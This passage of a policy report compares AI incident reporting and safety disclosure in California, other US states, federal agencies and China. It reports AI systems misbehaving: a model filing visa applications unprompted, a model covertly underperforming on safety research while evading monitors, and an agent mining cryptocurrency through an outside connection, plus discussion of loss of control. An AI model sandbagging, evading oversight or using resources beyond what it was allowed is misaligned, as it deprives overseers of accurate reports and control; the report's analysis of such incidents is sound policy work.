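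The US Constitution is a further obstacle because it forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. In practice, states do make some agreements without that consent. California has signed many nonbinding memoranda with other countries, and in 2020 a federal court upheld its agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets. But the European Commission needs an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality, and the more binding the agreement, the more it would look like one that needs Congress's approval. Even if the two sides found wording that let the Commission send Model Reports to California, the Commission would probably get no incident reports back.

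SB 53 gives the developer more freedom to share information abroad. The developer must send the 24-hour warning to an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and the law does not require that authority to be American. If a model were about to disable a hospital in Toronto, the Canadian police would be an obvious choice. The developer may also share with any government what it told California, subject to export controls and its contracts, because the secrecy rules in SB 53 bind the state.

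The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection does not cover reports to the EU's AI Office, even if the danger is in Europe.

### The first annual report

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will combine and anonymize the incidents, so readers will not learn which company's model was involved. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed.

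No incident report had appeared by early December 2026. The first is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. The entry shows nothing filed. Under the current definition, the first report may include few incidents or none.

Later reports could cover more. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, asked for advice on making "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including the kind that large developers had recently disclosed. The recommendations, delivered two months later, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and make companies more open about using AI to build new AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s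 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Legislature would have to enact them. They would give California more information, but the governor's summary does not mention sharing any of it abroad.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, according to Arnold and Llerena. An event that falls below California's reporting threshold should therefore fall below the threshold in the other two states. A foreign government cannot expect New York or Illinois to hold a report of a near miss that California did not require developers to report.

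New York's RAISE Act is deliberately similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul credited SB 53 as its basis when she signed it in December 2025, and CalMatters noted that a rewrite in 2026 would bring it closer to California's wording. New York sets a different deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is used to supervising large companies and handling their secrets. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York should have no mandatory reports yet.

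The laws' limits on sharing matter more to foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena criticize "some state laws" for restricting what states may do with assessments of companies' internal use of AI, citing information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They want such assessments to reach the federal government, which has the expertise and authority to deal with threats to national security. If a state can't share an assessment with Washington, Washington can't pass it on to an ally. New York's rewritten law was meant to follow California's language, so its rules on onward sharing probably leave out foreign governments, as California's do.

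There is a case for the restrictions, because a company will write more frankly about an unreleased model if it knows its summary will not circulate through several governments. Each extra copy is also another that spies could steal. But when a summary reveals a danger that only a national government can deal with, the restrictions keep it from the officials who could act. A narrow emergency exception would address much of this problem without circulating every summary.

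### What developers tell Washington

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a real government website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers "must immediately disclose" any incident caused by their models and quickly repair the damage. Hoefer reports that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

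A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding commands in a web page.

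The federal definition covers far more than California's. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, but they hurt nobody and would be hard to fit into SB 53's four categories. The federal practices also cover near misses and call for much more detail, including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agent's actions, a root-cause analysis and a report on lessons learned. If companies follow them and share the results, Washington will hold files that a foreign security agency would find useful.

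It is uncertain whether companies will do so. The task force said "must", but the published practices are voluntary, and the US has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A company that wants government contracts has good reason to cooperate anyway, but less reason to hand over a candid account of its mistakes that prosecutors might later read.

California could turn voluntary federal guidance into an enforceable duty. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent and is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chose this option would break California law if it failed to meet the federal standard. The federal standard would not have to require reports to California, so the details might go only to the federal government.

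The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets its information through agreements with developers. In August 2024, under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, it announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback on safety. The announcement did not give the confidentiality terms, but it shows that an allied government can take part in testing an unreleased model if the developer consents, even without a law on sharing.

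### From Washington to another government

California could lawfully share an incident report with the federal government, which could then lawfully pass it to the UK government. SB 53 allows California to share the report and puts no conditions on what the federal government does with it afterward. Federal law governs the transfer to the UK.

The main restriction is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. An official who broke it could go to prison for up to a year and would lose their job. The Act would be a serious obstacle to sharing a root-cause analysis full of technical detail. It would matter much less for a Californian incident report, which is less informative, because a date and a short, plain statement may contain no trade secrets.

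Different rules would apply to a classified report. Officials may release classified military information to a foreign government only under a formal disclosure policy, which requires them to consider whether the recipient can protect it and whether the release benefits the United States. That would exclude rivals and most neutral states, but close allies already have agreements and secure channels for such material. Some reports may well fall under these rules, since a Pentagon official is designing the reporting process and the NSA is among the agencies offering to receive reports. Classifying a report could then make it easier to give to Britain, though harder for anyone else to see.

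A foreign government could instead file a request under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which is open to people of any nationality. The exemption in SB 53 applies only to the state's Public Records Act, so it would not protect a copy held by a federal agency. But federal agencies can withhold classified records and confidential business information, and the NSA and other intelligence agencies cannot release records under the act to foreign governments or their representatives. NIST and CISA are not intelligence agencies, so a foreign government could request records from them, though it would probably receive little that the company had kept private.

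This assumes that state and federal officials want to cooperate. In announcing the November recommendations, the Governor of California accused the federal government of "reckless failure" to oversee AI. California has no duty to send the federal government anything, and the federal government has no duty to tell an ally what it receives, so an ally could wait a long time for a report that both were free to share.

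SB 53 does not distinguish allies from rivals once the federal government has a report. The obstacles to giving China a brief warning about a dangerous failure are mostly political. The president could decide to warn China, provided that officials had cleared any classified details in the warning for release and had authority to disclose any trade secrets.

### What the bills in Congress would change

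Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. That version would have given developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to report theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, or a model's use of deception to escape their controls, even if nobody was hurt. Federal officials would therefore have received many reports that California does not require. But the bill itself required even less information in each report: the date, the reasons the event qualified and whether internal use was involved. It left any further requirements for the reports' contents to future regulation.

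The bill would also have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and appear in a public federal register. They would have had to disclose their ultimate owners, at least to the Commerce Department. Foreign governments could have used the register to see which companies were working at the frontier, including any that had built a large model but released nothing. Incident reports would have gone through a confidential channel.

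By early December, Trahan had revised the bill and two other major proposals had appeared, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Either the approval process or the evaluators would give the federal government much more confidential information than it can now count on receiving. It is unclear whether any of the bills would authorize officials to share that information abroad.

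They could still make it easier for the EU to share information with the United States, because all three would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The EU may send confidential filings only to a foreign "regulatory authority". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation may not qualify as one, but the new regulator would, and it could receive European Model Reports on American companies once it had signed a confidentiality arrangement. The Commission would probably want American incident reports in return, so Congress would need to decide whether the regulator could supply them.

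## What does China's Cyberspace Administration hold, and what does it publish?

Chinese officials test chatbots before the public can use them, which no American law yet requires. The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a file on each chatbot and publishes a list with a few facts about every service that passes. A foreign government can use the list to find out who is building AI in China, but it contains almost nothing about what the models can do.

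The Cyberspace Administration collects this information through two procedures. For an algorithm filing, a company fills in an online form about how its software works. To register a generative AI service, the company must also submit safety tests and give officials access to the product. English-language accounts often confuse the two procedures because the Chinese term *beian* covers both, and translators translate it as either "filing" or "registration".

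### Algorithm filing

The form dates from March 2022, when China began regulating software that recommends posts, videos and products. In January 2023 the government extended it to "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate text, images, audio or video. These services must complete the form if they could shape public opinion or mobilize people.

A company has ten working days after launching a service to file the form with the central office. The company lists its name, the kind of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a safety self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. Because the deadline falls after launch, Bit Wise infers that officials meant the filing as a record, not a license. Chinese lawyers describe it as largely a formality.

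Foreign researchers learned more about the form from its user manual than from the published filings. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found their best evidence in the manual's screenshots, which showed that companies had to name every open-source and self-built data set they used in training, give its source, and state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. Companies also uploaded the self-assessment as a PDF, which the public cannot open. Sheehan and Du concluded that the filing apparently did not give the government direct access to companies' code, although some observers had thought it did.

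### Registering a generative AI service

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, mention only a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, officials built a much stricter process around them. It usually runs in this order:

1. The company completes an algorithm filing.
2. If the public will use the product, the company applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labeling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
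3. The company creates test accounts for the provincial office. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again.
4. The file goes to the central office, which completes the registration.

Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 thought that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Several believed that the regulator had outsourced testing, but none of them could name the contractors. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian puts the wait for a newly developed model at two to five months.

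If an application only calls a registered model over the internet, its operator registers with the local office and does not need a national registration.

The two procedures together cover more than content. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) advise companies that they will have to disclose their risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, and assessments of accuracy and cybersecurity. They also expect officials to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign infrastructure.

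| | Algorithm filing | Registration of a generative AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Central office, through a website | Provincial office, then the central one |
| What the company submits | Description of the algorithm, data sets and their sources, self-assessment | Self-assessment, user agreement, labeling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts |
| Do officials test the product? | Not as a rule | Yes, before launch |
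| What the public sees | Name, company, filing number, short description | Service name, company, region, date, registration number |

### What the national standard asks for

Since November 1, 2025, a national standard, translated into English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), has set out how developers should prepare for registration. The standard is a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports registration work, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its product approved.

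The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, including defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

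Developers must have at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them about political content or discrimination. Developers may divide the remaining 870 as they like.

At least 90 percent of the answers that testers sample must be free of all 31 risks. Testers also use a second set of at least 500 questions to check whether the model refuses what it should, and a third set of at least 500 to check that it does not refuse too much. The third set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

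Provincial offices often expect better scores than the written minimum. The 2024 draft of the standard required models to refuse more than 95 percent of the questions they should refuse. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise) reports that the technology company NetEase advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000.

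The developer samples each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer must also keep licenses for open-source data, contracts for data it bought, collection records for data it gathered itself, and proof that users agreed to the use of their conversations. Under the standard, assessors check samples of these records, so the regulator probably holds a description of the training data rather than the data itself.

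Even that description may be unreliable. Developers run the standard's tests themselves, and lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data were hard to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use forbidden data and conceal it. In its introduction to the translation, CSET also questions whether officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and updating their models quickly.

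Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly, so a foreign government that obtained successive lists could see which subjects had become sensitive. A registration file would be less useful for copying a model, because the standard does not require the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. The EU's documentation file includes both. The Chinese regulator may still learn them from a company's technical documentation.

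### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping someone write malware or make a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer could put questions about weapons under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require this.

The February 2024 document on which the standard is based told developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons. It gave no details about how to test for these abilities. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the passage, and the final version's list of risks does not restore it.

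The scoring method also suits censorship better than catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer tested a model on 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism, and it gave dangerous answers to all 50 but to none of the others. The model would score 97.5 percent, well above the 90 percent pass mark. That pass mark may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but even one useful answer about making a pathogen could be unacceptable. But the standard separately requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions, and officials would presumably notice such a failure in their own tests.

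Outsiders don't know everything that officials test. Insiders told Bit Wise that content would be "front and center", and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the testing puts the regime's political security first. There is no public evidence that officials routinely test for cyberattack skills, though they could be doing so without announcing it.

The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, does discuss loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. But the framework is guidance, and it does not require developers to add tests for these dangers to their registration files. Developers who publish anything on the subject do so voluntarily.

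Registration shows that a model satisfied Chinese officials, mainly about what it would say to the Chinese public. A foreign official should not take it as evidence that the model is safe in the sense used in European or Californian law.

### What the public list contains

China had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It registered another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 20 notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Figures for the first half of the year come from Digital Policy Alert and from a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

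| At the end of | Services registered nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The central office updates its list about every two months, while provincial offices publish their own additions as they go. A registration number can contain most of the information in an entry. For example, the education company TAL's mathematics model is registered as Beijing-MathGPT-20231016. Products already on the market must also display the name and number of the registered model they use. A foreign official can therefore open a Chinese app and see whose model it runs on, which a company elsewhere might not disclose.

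Foreign companies also appear on the list. In July 2026, Beijing's cyberspace office announced the registration of seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence. Sina Tech republished the notice as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The Chinese regulator therefore receives confidential filings from American companies, as the EU's AI Office does.

The list does not cover every Chinese AI product. In July 2026 the regulator announced that the first phase of a crackdown had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is several times the number of services and applications on the list.

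### What researchers could and could not learn

The first 30 algorithm filings, published in August 2022, disappointed outside researchers. Sheehan and Du found that they were usually one page long and contained little that an observer could not have guessed. The social network Weibo, for example, explained that it compiled its list of popular searches by adding measures of searching, discussion and sharing, then multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". It did not give the coefficient or explain how it measured searching, discussion or sharing.

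Later researchers learned more by collecting thousands of entries. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled 3,739 records up to April 2025, of which 3,234 were deep synthesis filings. Organizations with ties to the state accounted for about 22 percent and foreign companies for 0.5 percent. Trivium also picked out 1,104 tools that companies offered to other businesses, reasoning that their developers were more likely to be doing advanced work.

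The number of entries was a poor measure of a company's technical strength. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 because they had many subsidiaries and apps, while DeepSeek had three. A company can also file one model twice, as Baidu did with ERNIE for its consumer app and its business customers. Local governments also pay for registrations. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District had raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, so some of the growth may reflect subsidies more than new technology.

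Qian examined more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 and concluded that private companies, not the state, were leading Chinese AI development. Five provinces had over 80 percent of the entries. The registry is good evidence about the commercial market but much weaker evidence about the state's ambitions, because it leaves out military research, models that companies use only in-house and services they offer only abroad. Even a very large secret government project could be missing from it.

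The public registry also omits most technical progress. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, although R1's release in January 2025 surprised governments around the world. The national standard calls for a new internal assessment after an important update, but the registry rarely shows changes. The notice for September and October 2026 records 133 new services and one change to an existing entry.

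The government also does not publish test results or the names of services that have not yet passed. A model may be missing from the published list because it is awaiting approval or because its developer never applied, so outsiders need other evidence to interpret its absence.

### Reporting incidents

China has no equivalent of California's critical safety incident report for frontier AI. Its closest rules are national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 1, 2025. They cover events that harm networks, information systems or the data in them, whether the cause is an attack, a software flaw, human error or a natural disaster.

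Only incidents above a certain size need reporting, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report to the police and the authority responsible for their sector. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which has another hour to pass the most serious cases to Beijing. California, by comparison, usually allows 15 days.

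The first report describes the affected system, the harm and the response, along with whatever the operator knows about the cause and the attacker. The operator must then send a full account of the causes, responsibility and lessons within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The Chinese regulator may therefore hold a much more useful file than California's "short and plain statement", but the measures don't require the regulator to publish it.

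Whoever runs the affected network must report the incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer might have nothing to report unless its own systems were also affected. If the same agent attacked a hospital in Brazil, the measures would probably not apply. They also would not cover a model that deceived its developer in a test but harmed nothing. A foreign government could learn the most about a Chinese model's behavior from these cases.

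Other rules fill part of the gap. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance on emergencies involving generative AI. The guidance covers misinformation and cyberattacks, according to Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). A separate rule covers newly discovered software vulnerabilities.

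### Can anyone send this material abroad?

The Interim Measures require everyone who assesses or inspects a generative AI service to keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. Unlike the EU's AI Act (Article 78(5)), they have no clause on sharing confidential information with foreign regulators. A public-records request is unlikely to obtain this information, because China's open-government rules let agencies withhold trade secrets, state secrets and enforcement files.

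Most of a developer's file is probably a trade secret rather than a state secret, but officials could classify parts of it. Since May 2024, the revised State Secrets Law has also required agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning unclassified information that could cause harm if it got out. Lists of blocked keywords and the officials' own test questions are likely candidates for work secrets. Illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organization normally carries five to ten years in prison, or more in serious cases.

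Developers face a different restriction under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If a violation has serious consequences, authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan and revoke its license. The law does not define "law enforcement agency", but the term could well include a regulator that can fine companies, such as the European Commission.

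A Chinese developer that sells an advanced model in Europe could therefore face conflicting orders, because the Commission can fine it for withholding documents and China can fine it for handing them over. The AI Act offers a partial solution by requiring most developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there who keeps a copy of the technical documentation. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law would not obviously cover a copy already stored in Europe. But the developer would first have to send the copy there, and if Chinese officials considered the contents "important data", the transfer would need a security review by the Cyberspace Administration.

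The Chinese government can approve an exchange. Article 36 allows the authorities to answer foreign requests under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, and the State Secrets Law has a procedure for giving secrets to foreign organizations. Neither law limits this to friendly countries, so the government could lawfully warn the United States about a dangerous model. A Chinese developer, however, would need permission before answering an American enforcement agency's questions from files stored in China.

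## How do the public safety documents of US and Chinese developers compare?

Foreign officials who can't see a regulator's files can still read what developers publish. The leading American companies publish long documents on whether their models could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Chinese companies publish little about either danger, but several of them release the models themselves, so outsiders can run their own tests.

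### What American law makes public

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature specified what a large developer's published safety framework must explain, including:

- how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does then
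- how it uses outside evaluators
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
- how it responds to critical safety incidents
- how it makes sure that staff follow the framework.

Developers review the framework every year and must publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. A foreign official can therefore compare versions and see which promises developers have removed.

The law firm ZwillGen says that a system card satisfies the duty to publish a transparency report, so companies that already published system cards had little new to write.

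Developers may redact frameworks and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. Evidence that a model could help a weapons program could be redacted on at least two of these grounds. Developers decide what to remove, but they must keep the full text for five years, so California could later check whether a redaction was justified.

### What a system card contains

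Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model since surpassed by the company, is one of the more complete American documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, summarizes the card's tests for severe risks.

Eleven experts tried to get useful help from the model with biological and chemical weapons. They found it good at pulling together published research, but weaker on new approaches and overconfident about what would work in a laboratory. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether the model had crossed its threshold for helping to make known weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

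The model solved 96 percent of a set of hacking exercises on the first attempt, but Anthropic acknowledged that nearly all such exercises are too easy for the latest models. The company had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills during training. Britain's AI Security Institute separately tested the model on a simulated corporate network.

Anthropic also concluded that the model could not automate AI research. It had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Outsiders cannot check the second finding because it rested on the judgment of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with staff and observation of their work.

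The card therefore gives a foreign official specific results, including some unfavorable to the company. But Anthropic chose most of the tests and interpreted the results itself. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that none had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time, so the public documents contain little about the risk during that period.

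### Incidents, investors and the G7

OpenAI also publishes accounts of its models misbehaving. By October 16, 2026, it had published 19 cases involving its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 percent in matching tasks presented as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find the exact cause.

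A company has little reason to invent a finding like that, so a foreign reader can give it more weight than a claim that safeguards work. But the company still chooses which cases to publish, so the reader can't tell whether 19 published cases came from 20 incidents or 2,000.

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe in investor documents the risks that could seriously hurt the business, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. Lawyers tend to write these warnings broadly, so readers can rarely tell how likely the company thinks a danger is. The financial figures can be more useful. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A rival state could learn more about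 the company's growth plans from that figure than from a system card.

Some Chinese developers have similar duties to investors. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. DeepSeek is privately owned and doesn't have to publish anything for investors.

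Under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework, companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. In September 2025 the OECD analyzed the first 20 sets of answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had taken part, but no Chinese developer had. The common questions make it easier to compare companies' procedures, though few of them cover the test results of any particular model.

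### What Chinese developers have published

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China published safety commitments from 17 companies, by China Daily's count, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior and be more open about what the models can and can't do. They did not promise to publish a safety framework or name a level of capability at which they would stop. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

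The most detailed Chinese framework comes from outside the leading companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend its release, development or both.

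The laboratory then tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. According to the newsletter Import AI, its findings were much like those of American companies. The models posed some real risk of helping with weapons and showed early signs of deception and self-replication, although the laboratory judged that none had crossed a red line. A foreign official can learn from this work how Chinese experts think about severe risks, but it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

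The companies' own documents contain much less detail. The Future of Life Institute found no biological or cyber risk assessment in what DeepSeek published about its V4 model. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 included a safety evaluation, but the evaluation mainly measured how often the model gave harmful answers, not how much the model could help an expert build a weapon.

Alibaba published no such assessment for Qwen 3.5 Max either. But the institute's reviewers credited the company with being more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. For example, in a paper on an experimental agent called ROME, researchers working with Alibaba reported that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used their chips to mine cryptocurrency during training, without being told to do either.

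Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding weaknesses in real software. The company presented the score as evidence of the model's skill and did not assess the risk. It reported no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Two months later, it was advertising GLM-5.3's success at finding weaknesses in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also delayed releasing that model's weights because of the cyber risk.

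Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described tests of whether the model refused requests about crimes, including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Such tests show whether a model will help, but not how useful its help would be. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi had introduced restrictions on offensive hacking.

State-backed testers publish some results too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, has tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, but anonymized most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026 the academy released a new benchmark with much more emphasis on severe risks, Concordia AI reported. Unless the academy also starts naming models, readers abroad won't know which developer did badly.

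### How outside assessments score them

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover topics including their training data, their models' basic design and how people use their products. Neither assessment covers Moonshot.

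| Developer | Safety Index, overall (out of 4.3) | Safety Index, risk assessment | Safety Index, information sharing | Transparency Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 31 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | 14 |
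| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 32 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | D- | 18 |

American companies are more open about what could go wrong with a model, while Chinese companies are often more open about how they built it. OpenAI scores nearly five times as high as DeepSeek on the Safety Index but only three points higher on the Transparency Index, which measures different things. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI and Google no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Anyone can find these details in an open model's files.

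Neither index gives credit for the contents of a filing that only a regulator can read. The Future of Life Institute used public documents and a company survey, and published the answers it received. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to respond. The institute also explained Chinese law to its reviewers and says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they work under, so the companies may have received some credit for having a legal duty. The Transparency Index relied on reports that companies prepared for publication. Its researchers gathered the information themselves for companies that did not submit a report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

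Besides publishing an annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI runs a platform that tests models directly, so the results do not depend on what companies disclose. A poor result on the platform suggests that a model is dangerous, whereas a poor score on the other two indices may only mean that a company discloses little. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

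### Why do Chinese developers publish less?

Legal duties explain part of the gap. All five American companies on the Safety Index have published safety frameworks, and none of the other four has. But companies began publishing frameworks before California required them to. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies worldwide had frameworks by late 2025, many because of promises made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. xAI, Zhipu and Mistral all made the same promise in Seoul, but only xAI, which now has a legal duty to publish, has a framework. The law may matter less for starting the practice than for making reluctant companies keep to it.

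California's law would probably not require Z.ai to publish a framework even if it applied to the company. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gives Z.ai's 2025 revenue as $105 million, well below the $500 million that makes a developer "large". Alibaba's revenue is far above that figure, but the law would cover the company only if it had also trained a model above the computing threshold.

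Another possibility is that Chinese companies report severe risks to the state but not to the public. This is less convincing, because the national standard for their filings doesn't specifically require tests for weapons or loss of control. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), observers at China's main AI conference say Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. A company with that attitude has little reason to run tests that nobody requires. This could change, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and biological risks.

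Graylin and colleagues also discuss China's shortage of computing power, which leaves less for safety testing. Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was less than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A lack of resources could explain why a small developer tests little, but it does not explain why a large one publishes no framework. Alibaba is one of China's richest companies, yet it scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai, and writing down who can stop a release requires no computing power.

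### Can open weights replace disclosure?

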